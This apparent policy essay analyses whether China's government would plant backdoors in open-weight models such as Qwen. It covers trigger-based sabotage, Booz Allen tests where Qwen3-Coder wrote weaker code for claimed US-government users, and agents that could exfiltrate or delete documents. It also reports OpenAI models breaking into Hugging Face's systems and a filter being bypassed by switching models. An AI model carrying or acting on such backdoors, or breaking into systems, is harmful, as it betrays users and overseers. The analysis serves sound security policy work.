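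Fedasiuk admits that no certificate can guarantee a model has no backdoor. He aims to make poisoning hard enough to deter casual attackers, so his standards are least likely to stop a state that designs its own backdoor and controls the training. His proposals therefore make most sense if state backdoors are one risk among several, and they would be a poor response if Beijing were likely to plant one. He seemed relaxed about at least part of the problem in August, when, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), he said that developers can train the censorship out of a Chinese model and that product labels can deal with the risk.

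### Whether a downloaded model is a hub

A well-known theory supports the idea that wide adoption brings access. In the 2019 article "Weaponized Interdependence", the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that global networks tend to concentrate power. Most traffic in a network such as international finance passes through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub and institutions able to exploit it can watch what other countries send through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut them off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

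One of their main cases is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

A chatbot hosted in China is a hub in this sense, because users' questions pass through it, the authorities can demand to see them, and the company can close an account. A downloaded file of weights is not, because nothing more needs to pass through the lab once a user has it. Alibaba cannot see what Airbnb's copy of Qwen is doing or switch it off. The closest thing to a hub for open-weight models is Hugging Face, an American company that runs the largest site for downloading them.

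Chinese labs keep some power over future versions of their models. The House committees note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. But a user who lost access to the next Qwen would still have the current one, so withholding new versions would give China only weak leverage.

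Open-weight models are concentrated in a different way, because thousands of products can derive from one file. Whoever alters that file before its release can affect all of them, provided the change survives later training. But they get only one chance, and by default no information comes back. A backdoored agent could copy documents out of a foreign network or shut down on a signal, secretly restoring Beijing's ability to monitor users and cut them off, which it gave up by publishing the weights.

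Farrell and Newman's theory therefore helps explain why an intelligence service might want a backdoor, but it gives less reason to think the government would approve one. When the public learned in 2006 that the US Treasury was reading SWIFT's records, banks kept using the network because they had no real alternative, so exposure did Washington little harm. Companies that use Qwen, however, can switch to American models or to older versions of Qwen that they trust.

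### The power to compel and the choice to use it

The main objection to the whole argument is that Beijing's power to compel a lab doesn't show that it would choose to use that power. Remler's own premises are consistent with this objection. He counts development among the party's core interests alongside security, and he thinks the spread of Chinese models serves the party well. A backdoor would put that success at risk, and calling all the interests non-negotiable doesn't settle which of them would give way if they conflicted.

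Official doctrine also doesn't simply put security first. Webster notes that Xi Jinping listed openness first and "security and controllability" second when he set out four views on AI in July 2026. Xi said in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and China's main regulation on generative AI calls for equal emphasis on the two. Officials can use such formulas to argue for either side when development and security conflict.

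The argument about compulsion still shows that the labs' owners, who have the most to lose from a scandal, are not much of a check. Any restraint would have to come from officials, who wouldn't personally bear DeepSeek's losses. This makes a backdoor more likely than it would be in a country with independent courts, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

That is enough for many of the people making the argument, because Remler, Fedasiuk and the committees are advising the American government on which products to trust. A defence ministry can sensibly reject a model over a one percent chance of sabotage, since the damage could be enormous and other models are available. But predicting that Beijing will order the sabotage takes much stronger evidence.

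The best evidence of that kind would be a record of Beijing doing the same with earlier exports, and Remler believes one exists. He writes of "extensive evidence" that the FCC and its counterparts in allied countries found backdoors in Huawei's hardware and software, and sees this as a preview of what could happen with AI. If Huawei put them there on the state's orders, they would show that Beijing has been willing to risk a national champion's reputation for access. But a security hole shows willingness only if it was deliberate, and the FCC could exclude Huawei without proving intent.

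## The case that dependence serves Beijing better than a backdoor

Huawei's exports also support a third view, that Beijing gains more from supplying technology foreigners can't do without than from spying through it. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026), a law professor at Fordham University, argues that Huawei's power came from customers having to come back, never from a backdoor. She sees China repeating the strategy with AI models. She doesn't predict whether Beijing would tamper with them, but her account suggests that a government that can get leverage openly has less need of sabotage and would risk losing that leverage by trying it.

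### How Huawei's customers came to depend on it

China spent two decades lending Huawei's customers the money to buy telecoms networks. A Samsung executive told British lawmakers that no company seeking a profit could match the resulting prices. Besides revenue, the sales brought Huawei the lead in declared patents essential to the 5G standard, and gave China the standing to propose a new architecture for the internet at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency.

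Sharma's most detailed case is Ethiopia. In 2006 ZTE, China's other large telecoms supplier, offered the country $1.5 billion in state credit for a national network, without requiring it to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But the government had awarded enormous contracts without competitive bidding, and it lost so much bargaining power that it eventually split the follow-on work between ZTE and Huawei to avoid depending on a single Chinese supplier.

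Replacing Chinese technology entirely is slow even for a rich country. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, and after six years and a much larger budget, the work is still unfinished.

Sharma writes that no case of anyone using a Huawei backdoor for state espionage has been publicly confirmed. This doesn't directly contradict Remler's claim that regulators found backdoors in Huawei's products, because a security hole can exist without anyone having spied through it. The lack of confirmed cases only modestly supports the third view, since a successful spying operation would also leave no public trace.

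### What surrounds the weights

Sharma accepts that the comparison fails for the weights, because users keep their copies and no government can embargo them or remove them like a radio mast. She thinks the dependence comes from everything else users need: chips, cloud services, trained engineers and the next version of the model.

She gives several examples of Chinese companies supplying these together. In 2025, Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt alongside an Arabic language model, and has pledged to train 300,000 people in Pakistan. When DeepSeek released a new model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day.

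So far this dependence is weak, and Sharma herself calls it "shallow." Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models deliberately use both American and Chinese base models. Sharma's examples are better evidence that Chinese companies sell related products, as American companies also do, than that any country is unable to switch suppliers.

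### Five motives for giving models away

If dependence is the prize, it should show up among China's reasons for releasing models free. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, a paper for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, set out five:

1. **Low cost.** Chinese labs train cheaply because they use efficient designs, learn from one another's releases and, according to American accusations, distil American models.
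2. **Prestige.** Strong free models show other governments that they need not rely on American AI.
3. **Undercutting rivals.** OpenAI and Anthropic charge for access to models they keep closed. A free model that is good enough for most business uses limits what they can charge.
4. **Cheap capital.** Capital controls keep households' savings in state-owned banks, which gives the government money to steer into technology. Fierce competition among the labs then pushes prices towards zero.
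5. **Selling infrastructure.** Free models create demand for things China sells, including cloud services and energy equipment. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34 percent in the year to September 2025, and the authors credit much of its AI business to developers running free Qwen models on its paid servers.

A proven backdoor would damage China's prestige, let American labs charge more for being trusted, and drive customers away from Alibaba's servers. It would therefore undermine the motives that explain what China gets from open models. The other two motives explain how China can afford the models, and a backdoor would not affect them because it would not make training more expensive or empty the state banks.

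Kotasthane and colleagues expect the policy to last for some time, because it could survive the loss of any one motive. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) puts more weight on necessity, and describes open release as a way to offset China's shortage of computing power. On that account, Beijing's interest in openness might fade as the shortage eased. Kotasthane and colleagues doubt one version of this explanation, that labs publish weights because they lack the chips to serve users themselves. Alibaba has the most computing power of any Chinese lab and also publishes the most.

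They also point to the software that turns models into agents, where distrust may already be costing Chinese labs money. Profits are moving from models to this software. Because it needs users' passwords and acts on their behalf, Chinese labs may struggle to win foreign customers for it. The labs have little of that business to lose now, but a backdoor scandal could end their chances of winning it.

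### Two feedback loops

China's gains might also compound. Luong (2026) describes two self-reinforcing processes in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

The first is digital. A lab publishes a model, developers around the world adapt it and publish their versions, other labs learn from those, and the resulting better models attract more users. In late 2025 the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a small video-captioning model that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had adapted from one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

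The second loop runs through factories, warehouses and robots. Cheap models make AI affordable there, the machines produce data that nobody could collect from the web, and the data improve the models, which can then do harder jobs. In one Guangdong factory, AI trained on camera footage improved quality inspection, cutting equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saving over 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. Small, specialised models connect the two loops, because developers can adapt them from free base models and run them without the most advanced chips. Luong concludes that American chip controls do little to slow the second loop.

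Foreign distrust would do little to slow it either. The digital loop relies partly on foreign developers, who could leave after a scandal, but Chinese factories would probably keep using Chinese models. To the extent that Beijing's long-term advantage comes from factories, Beijing has less to lose abroad than the case for restraint implies.

But the loops also create a risk inside China, because Chinese companies build on the same files that foreigners download, as ByteDance did with Qwen. A backdoor meant for foreign ministries could end up in a Guangdong factory, where a foreign intelligence service that discovered the trigger could use it.

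### When restriction would begin to pay

Kotasthane and colleagues don't expect Beijing to keep Chinese models open out of principle. They name three conditions, to be met roughly in order, that would make restricting the best ones rational.

The first is consolidation among Chinese AI labs. Developers had registered 820 language models with China's internet regulator by early 2026. The authors think Beijing could coordinate a handful of labs but not hundreds, and the weaker labs are already dropping out.

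Next, foreign customers would have to rely so heavily on Chinese cloud services that they would stay and pay if the free downloads stopped. This has barely begun. Developers have published over 200,000 models derived from Qwen, but that count is weak evidence of whether businesses could afford to switch.

Finally, further free releases would have to stop bringing China much benefit. That would happen once American labs could no longer charge premium prices and other labs outside China, such as Meta and France's Mistral, were keeping prices down without Chinese help. American labs can still charge a premium, so this condition hasn't been met.

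The authors expect gradual restrictions from about late 2028, perhaps starting with a six-month delay before developers release the weights of top models. That date is a judgement based on a causal diagram, and Beijing has already moved sooner than it implies. In October, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) described draft export controls.

Even with all three conditions met, restriction might fail. Its success would depend on the "compensation delay", the paper's term for the time labs elsewhere need to fill the gap. If they need only a few months, China loses customers and gains no leverage. If they need 12 to 18 months, it can bargain with countries that have built on its models. According to the paper, China never restricted exports of solar panels, although it dominated the market, because it profited from selling them everywhere.

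### A model that keeps working

The best reply to fears of dependence is that a downloaded model keeps producing text whatever its maker does, just as a solar panel keeps producing electricity. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter that Nvidia published, presents open weights as protection against being locked into a single provider.

An incident in July 2026 supports the letter. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models. Sherman (2026) reports in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that their safety filters blocked the malicious code the company needed to submit. It turned instead to Zhipu's GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. Sherman concludes that a ban on Chinese models could hurt American security, but accepts that such models could contain backdoors.

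Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox* counters that if China stopped publishing its strongest models, existing products would not break but would "fall behind". Sequoia is a venture capital firm that wants American labs to license their models for training other models, so it has an interest in raising this concern. But it cites a real example, in which Thinking Machines, an American lab, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of refining its own model, Inkling. A lab that uses each new Chinese model to improve its own would lose that help if the releases stopped.

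Governments are similarly exposed. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, reports on an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of 40 language-model projects that disclosed their approach, 23 built at least partly on an existing open-weight model, though not necessarily a Chinese one. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that Europe would swap one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically.

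The threat of falling behind is much weaker than the threat of a network shutdown, because it takes months to have an effect and works only if nobody else publishes a comparable model. So Beijing has little leverage it can use now, though it may gain more later.

### What this view predicts about backdoors

If the third view is right, Beijing would plant few backdoors but could still exploit other countries' dependence on its models. It might raise prices, hold back its best models or demand diplomatic favours for access, all without tampering with the models' weights. The House committees' accusation that Beijing wants American companies "addicted" fits this view at least as well as it fits a plan for sabotage.

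But this restraint should weaken as users become less able to leave. The damage from an exposed backdoor depends on how much Beijing's position is worth and what share of it Beijing would lose. If the position were worth 100 and exposure drove away four-fifths of users, Beijing would lose 80. If the position later doubled in value but only a fifth of users could leave, it would lose 40. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how Beijing could have more influence than before and less reason to protect it, as Washington did with SWIFT.

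Beijing therefore has the most reason for restraint when many foreigners use its models but can still easily drop them. This is roughly the situation now, if Sharma and the Takshashila paper are right that lock-in is at an early stage. Beijing would then have little leverage over these users today, but a scandal would be damaging because they could easily leave.

Lock-in would also reduce the need for a backdoor in the weights. The Takshashila argument concerns customers who cannot leave Chinese cloud services, and they would already be sending their data to a Chinese company. A backdoor would be most useful against people who run Qwen on private servers, because they are harder to spy on by other means, but they are also among those most able to respond to one by switching models.

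### Pursuing leverage and access together

Beijing can have both dependence and covert access as long as the access stays secret. Threatening to withhold the next Qwen might persuade a ministry abroad to change a policy, but it would not reveal what that ministry had written to Washington. An intelligence service that wanted those letters would gain little from China's Commerce Ministry's leverage, and every new dependent user would be another possible target.

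On the third view, Beijing has more to lose if someone finds a backdoor. The view's most serious weakness is that, like the argument from reputation, it doesn't show that Beijing expects anyone to find one.

Dependence does give Beijing a reason to wait. Each new release gives the supplier another chance to alter what returning users download, so Beijing could leave this year's models clean and keep the option for later. Planting a backdoor now would risk discovery while customers can still leave, and many of them might replace the model before the access became useful. But if Beijing is holding back for this reason, it has only postponed the decision, and foreign users could not tell whether it was waiting or had decided to leave the models alone.

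## How much influence is at stake, and for how long

Beijing can put off planting a backdoor only while Chinese labs keep publishing open models, and in June 2026 Chinese officials began discussing whether to limit those releases. If Beijing expects to end them in a few years, it has less future influence to lose than if it expects them to continue, and so less reason to protect its reputation.

The influence at stake is hard to measure, even today. Chinese leaders clearly want it, and foreigners have downloaded Chinese models in enormous numbers, but it is much less clear that the downloads have improved anyone's opinion of China.

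### What Chinese leaders have promised

Chinese officials were promoting open source before modern language models existed. Webster traces the phrase "open source and openness" to the 2017 AI plan, which came out just after the Google paper that led to today's models. The plan's drafters, who could not have foreseen those models, had in mind open software development and the sharing of advances between industries. Officials only later applied the phrase to downloadable weights.

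The promotion since then has been steady but brief. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment notes in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026) that Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative had a single line encouraging open-source AI. In July 2025 China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where, Geopolitechs (2025) reported, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new international AI organisation. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says one aim of the plan was to help developing countries in "truly accessing and utilizing AI".

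Xi himself gave the keynote at the same conference for the first time on 17 July 2026. He urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). Only "open source" clearly refers to AI models. Sheehan points out that Chinese officials use "openness" for many things, especially trade and investment.

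Specialists disagree about how firmly that line commits Beijing. Sheehan thinks it restates existing policy. He would have expected a stronger endorsement if the leadership were fully committed to open releases, because open models are China's best selling point abroad and much of the speech was a sales pitch. He also notes that Xi's conclusion began with an old saying about wise people adapting to change, which he tentatively reads as leaving room for a different policy. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China saw more commitment in the line. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert reactions, she wrote that China isn't ready to give up open source, because its popularity offers a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make the world depend on Chinese technology.

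Sheehan's caution seems justified, since none of these lines guarantees that labs will be allowed to keep publishing their best models. But the speech would make a scandal more damaging. Xi said AI "should be a trusted tool for humanity" and objected to countries putting their own security above that of others. If someone found a Chinese state backdoor a year later, newspapers could quote those words against him.

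The speech may also affect arguments inside the government. Sheehan explains that officials cite Xi's words to advance their own goals, in everything from regulatory fights to grant applications. A ministry that objected to tampering could cite the line on open source, but an intelligence service could cite the passages on security, so the speech doesn't settle which would win.

### A success the state adopted afterwards

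The Chinese government supports open source but did not necessarily plan the success of Chinese models. DeepSeek rose with little state help, and Webster thinks its R1 model surprised many Chinese officials, who hadn't realised how close China was to the American frontier. He also says that start-ups publish weights partly because the attention helps them raise money and recruit.

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, talked to lab leaders at the 2026 conference. He concludes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written with Triolo and colleagues, that commercial motives explain the labs' openness better than political ones. Alibaba's behaviour fits his view. It offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only as a hosted service, then resumed publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8, while seeking a share of the revenue from other companies that host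 them.

In deciding whether to risk this influence, a calculating government should consider what it would lose now, not how easily it gained it. An accidental success may be harder to replace than a planned one. The State Council can fund more laboratories, but it could not simply order another company to repeat what DeepSeek did in January 2025.

The government has also tied itself more closely to the labs since then. Graylin describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned, with a valuation that rests on its standing as a national champion and on expected state support. Central and local governments are seeking shares in other AI start-ups too. He reports that firms planning to expand abroad often resist because they know state ownership can put off foreign customers. This is some of the better evidence that distrust of the Chinese state already hurts these companies, and that their managers know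 it.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Members include Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa and Senegal, but no major Western democracy joined.

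Xi offered developing countries three things the next day:

- 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years.
- Centres for cooperation on AI applications, run with regional groups such as the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.
- Access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI.

The offers are fairly small. Sheehan believes the 5,000 places are for individual trainees, which could make the programme very modest. He suspects China will deliver less than it did under the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme, because its economy has slowed and the government has less money to spend.

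Free models cost the Chinese government much less than railways. China's 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization already included sharing open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The final agreement's aims are vaguer, and China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) summarises them as international cooperation and the safe, equitable development of AI. Chatham House argues that the models matter mainly because few governments would pay much attention to Beijing's ideas about governing AI if people around the world weren't already using impressive Chinese models.

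It is too early to tell whether the organisation will have much influence. Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to set up bodies for governing technology have mostly disappointed. She finds this offer more attractive than most because many developing countries can't afford the best American models and resent rules they had no part in writing. But she wants to see a broader range of countries join first. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that the Chinese documents will convince people that Beijing would put its promises of equality ahead of its political preferences.

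The membership weakens the argument that concern for its reputation would deter Beijing from planting a backdoor, because most of the governments it is courting are not its spies' main targets. A backdoor that responded only to American military networks would do no direct harm to Senegal or Indonesia, and their governments might be less outraged than Washington, particularly if they assumed that American agencies do similar things. Beijing could hope to keep most of its influence in such countries even after a scandal.

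That would be a risky bet, though, because Senegal's ministries would have downloaded the same file as everyone else. If investigators found one hidden trigger in it, nobody could easily show the ministries that there were no others. A government that had joined a Chinese-led AI organisation partly because it distrusted American technology would then have one fewer reason to remain a member.

### What the adoption figures count

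The largest figure in circulation is the cumulative download count for Alibaba's Qwen models, which had reached nearly one billion by August 2026, according to Chatham House, citing the South China Morning Post. Downloads don't measure the number of users, because a single developer's servers may fetch the same file hundreds of times during testing, while a company that downloads a model once can use it to answer millions of customers.

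The count of models derived from Qwen has a similar weakness, because it includes every published adaptation, whether or not anyone else ran it. Both figures mainly show that Qwen is extremely popular with developers.

Named customers are better evidence of real use. Reuters columnist Robyn Mak, quoted by Forkast, observed in March 2026 that companies including Airbnb and the German engineering group Siemens had openly used Chinese models. Any list of open users will always be incomplete because some companies prefer not to advertise which models they built on, as Anysphere's case showed. The models' quality also gives companies good reason to adopt them. Chatham House reports that Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, released in July, ranked in the top three on the Vals Index, a comparison of leading models, and cost much less to run than its American rivals.

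Revenue would be the best guide to what the labs could lose. Graylin found that Chinese labs earn little at home from text chatbots and general assistants. Their growth now comes from foreign demand for running their models, and a rising share of their income comes from abroad. He gives no total for this foreign income. Much of it comes from hosted services, which a backdoor in published weights would not directly affect, but few customers would keep sending data to a company whose published models were found to be compromised.

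There is less evidence of adoption by governments. Malaysia's short-lived DeepSeek announcement suggests that American pressure can undo an adoption even when the government wants it. Signing the agreement in Shanghai doesn't prove that a signatory uses Qwen, since the agreement doesn't oblige anyone to install it.

### Whether use turns into goodwill

Soft power is influence through attraction, and people can use a product without being drawn to the country that made it. A programmer in São Paulo who picks Qwen because it is cheap and works well may have no opinion of Beijing. Webster's suggestion that people who build on Chinese models might come to view China more kindly is a guess, and he cites no survey to support it.

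A survey could test the guess by following the same people from before they started using the models until after, or by comparing users with similar people who had never used any. Simply finding that users have a higher opinion of China would prove little, because people who already liked China would probably be quicker to try its models.

Adoption of Chinese models has clearly not improved China's image in Washington. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America wrote in the DigiChina collection that Kimi K3 "sparked a firestorm among U.S. policymakers". In July, Uren thought the Trump administration was certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist (*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). In October, China's Commerce Ministry was still objecting to U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese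 AI companies*, 2026).

American restrictions on Chinese models would leave fewer American companies running them. Beijing would then have less reason for restraint, because it would have fewer American customers to lose, but a backdoor could also reach fewer American systems.

Even if the doubts about goodwill are right, the argument about backdoors can still hold, because it requires only that foreigners be willing to install Chinese models, which they can do without liking China. Goodwill does affect how much Beijing has to lose. If Beijing gains only sales, it could lose roughly what the labs and cloud companies earn abroad, which is small for an economy of China's size. It has much more to lose if the models also help it win votes in standards bodies and members for its new organisation, though no one has estimated how much.

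### The talks about limiting downloads

In June 2026 the state newspaper China Daily carried a statement that China had "firmly rejected closed and exclusive development models". The same month, officials began meeting technology companies to discuss closing some models to foreigners.

Reuters reported on 7 July that Beijing was considering limiting foreign access to advanced AI models. According to Trivium China's summary of the report, *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce led talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Nusca (2026), in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*, adds that the talks covered both open and closed models, including some not yet released. Two weeks later the Financial Times described wider consultations on models, training data and chip designs. According to Chatham House's account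 of that report, officials had discussed whether foreigners should be able to download the weights of Chinese models at all.

Nobody had decided anything by then. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* listed options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

By contrast, the lab leaders Graylin met in Shanghai that month reported no government pressure to stop publishing weights. He offers three possible explanations: the labs had not heard about the policy, officials disagreed about it, or officials were planning something narrower than a general move to closed models. If Reuters is correct that Alibaba and Z.ai attended the meetings, the first explanation can't be right for them, though it could be for other labs.

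The motive is also uncertain. Trivium China thinks Beijing wanted a power like one Washington was developing, to control access to dangerous models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is exceptionally good at finding software flaws. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, could not tell whether officials were worried about AI behaving dangerously or about losing Chinese know-how to foreigners. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* pointed out that restrictions could undermine Beijing's offer of open models as a development tool for poorer countries. Officials considered restrictions anyway, which suggests that they would give up some influence for a good enough reason.

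### The October draft

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published draft changes to the country's technology export catalogue that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted, and that the Commerce Ministry called the revision routine.

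*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports the draft's thresholds for large models, citing a WeChat account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. The controls would apply to a model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, has more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. They would also ban the export of large models trained on what China classes as "core data". Kimi K3 is well above the parameter threshold, so the draft covers the kind of model that gives the champion labs their reputation.

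Several exemptions would soften the controls. According to AsiaOne, they would not apply to technology that is already public, so nobody would have to withdraw Kimi K3. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes as automatic. Foreigners could still use even restricted models through apps, websites and paid interfaces.

Open releases continued in the first week. Exporters of certain technologies had to register from the day the draft came out, and by 22 October the CCTV-linked account reported that DeepSeek and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, had registered and obtained the right to publish openly and license their models overseas. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the weights of Z.ai's newest model, GLM-5.3, were also available to download. Public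 comment on the draft closed on 15 November, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Thorbecke concluded that Beijing was making clear it could stop the flow of models, though it was not doing so.

A licensing system would give the ministries that run it one more reason to oppose backdoors, even if they approved every application. At present the government could blame a compromised model on a careless lab or a rogue engineer. If the Commerce Ministry had licensed that model for export, foreigners would find it much easier to hold the state responsible, although a licence wouldn't prove that anyone in the ministry had known about the backdoor.

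The draft would exempt hosted services, which send foreign users' data to Chinese companies, while regulating products that let users keep their data at home. The reason may be innocent, since a hosted model's weights never leave the developer's servers and the technology stays under Chinese control. But if the rules eventually pushed foreign customers towards hosted services, Chinese intelligence could get more of their data without tampering with any weights.

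### What might change Beijing's mind

Webster argues that Chinese officials must have found the risks of releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, because they could have stopped the releases and didn't. He expects them to restrict open releases only if security risks that they can't reduce in other ways outweigh the benefits to China's economy and reputation.

He thinks political dissent is an unlikely trigger, though some observers expect the party to fear that free models will help its opponents organise. Chinese users must verify their identity at several stages to get online and post. Anyone who tried to escape those controls by running a top model privately could need hardware worth millions of dollars, and would still have to reach people over platforms the state watches.

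Cyberattacks on China worry him more. American and British government testers rated the hacking abilities of recent Chinese models well below those of the best American ones, but found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that as open models approach the abilities of Mythos, China may decide, as the United States did, that they are too dangerous to release. Webster agrees that this could happen but doubts that any particular level of ability would be decisive. China was vulnerable to American hackers before these models existed, and other attackers would need skill and computing power as well as a good model.

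A demonstration that a model could help create a dangerous pathogen might also alarm the leadership. But officials could then require labs to remove hazardous material from the training data, or to train their models to refuse requests for such help, and let open releases continue.

China's slight lag behind the United States may also make its officials more patient. People in Silicon Valley usually estimate that the best Chinese open models trail the leading American ones by about six months. Chinese experts told Webster that any extraordinary danger would therefore probably appear in America first, giving Beijing time to block its own labs' next releases.

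The labs might close their models without a government order. Schaefer expects rising training costs to make paid, closed models more tempting, and Mak mentions pressure from investors who want profits. Commercial pressure could close the models sooner than any change in the law, although Alibaba's return to open weights with Qwen 3.8 shows that labs can also reverse such decisions.

Webster is wary of predicting that China will abandon open models. He recalls a professor who said that American scholars who kept asking why China had not become a democracy as it grew richer were waiting for Godot, and he suspects that the wait for China to close its models may be similar. The October draft, which came two months after his article, fits it fairly well because it adds controls while leaving a path for open releases. A gradual tightening on the most capable models, as in the Takshashila forecast,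 now looks more likely than a sudden end to openness.

### How closure would change the incentives

If Chinese labs stopped publishing weights, Beijing would have less reputation to protect in open models, which would weaken its main reason not to plant backdoors in them. But it would also have no new open models to plant them in, so its intelligence services could use only any backdoors they had already planted.

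The years just before a closure could be more dangerous than the years after it. People who expect to keep dealing with each other have a reason to behave well, but that reason disappears near the end. Game theorists call this the last-round problem. If Beijing secretly decided that labs would publish no top models after 2028, a backdoor in that year's Qwen would no longer put later open releases at risk, because there wouldn't be any. Foreign companies wouldn't know that this Qwen was the last, and they might run it for years for lack of a newer one.

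Two things limit this danger. First, Beijing would presumably close the models to sell access to them, so it would need foreigners to trust the hosted versions, and a scandal over the last open Qwen would drive those customers away. Second, old models lose their value as targets once users replace them, and a company that wanted the best model might switch to an American one within months.

Chinese labs are more likely to close partially, holding back their strongest models but still publishing smaller ones, which already account for many downloads. That would leave Beijing's incentives closer to what they are today, because it would still have a reputation to protect among users of the smaller models. Organisations that insisted on the strongest Chinese models would have to use them on Chinese companies' servers, where spying on users would not require a backdoor.

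An abrupt ban after an accident would be a different case, because an intelligence service would not know in advance which release would be the last.

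## What a backdoor would be worth to an intelligence service

Beijing would have to weigh its influence against what it could steal or disrupt through a backdoor, which depends mostly on what users connect the model to.

### A chatbot on a closed network

Suppose a foreign ministry uses Qwen to summarise diplomatic cables on a network with no internet connection. The model would process secrets, but its summaries would go only to the ministry's own staff. Kyle Miller, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in an August Nikkei Asia article, republished by KrASIA, that data flowing to Beijing from a model on the user's own machines "simply cannot happen".

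He is right about this kind of chatbot. A backdoor in it would give an intelligence service almost nothing. It could still slant the summaries or make the model useless on a chosen date, but nobody in Beijing would see the summaries or know whether anyone had believed them, and the ministry's staff could go back to reading the cables themselves.

### A coding assistant

A model that writes software can affect systems it has no connection to. A backdoor could make it leave security holes in the code it writes for certain customers, but an intelligence service would benefit only if five things happened: the model wrote the flaw, the programmers missed it, their company put the code into use, the service found out where the code was running, and it exploited the flaw before someone fixed it. As an illustration, if each step had an even chance of success, the whole plan would work about 3 percent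 of the time. With thousands of customers, the service might well get into some company's systems, though perhaps not the ones it wanted.

A backdoor could identify some of its targets from their code. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, pointed out in Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears* that programmers need not tell a model who they work for. Coding tools increasingly feed the model existing code automatically, and that code often begins with a licence notice naming the company or agency that owns it.

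Heim was discussing Booz Allen's tests, in which Qwen3-Coder wrote much more vulnerable code when told its users worked for the US government. He found it "pretty implausible" that its developers had done this on purpose, and Booz Allen says it has no proof that they did. Two other Chinese models showed much smaller increases, 20 percent for MiniMax's and 5 percent for DeepSeek's, and Moonshot's Kimi showed none. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London objected that the prompts were unnatural, since a real government employee would be unlikely to tell a model he worked for the FBI. The testers looked for common mistakes that any hacker could exploit, such as passwords written into the code.

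Accidental flaws also make planted ones less valuable. In July, Uren noted that the maintainers of Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers, had disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days, and that researchers had probably found them with AI. An intelligence service can use similar tools to look for vulnerabilities in foreign software without risking Alibaba's reputation.

### An agent with outside connections

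An agent can carry out the harmful step itself. If a company lets an agent use its files, its email and the internet, a backdoor could make the agent send documents to an outsider or delete them. Miller's assurance doesn't cover this case, because the agent can send data out even though the model runs on the company's own machines.

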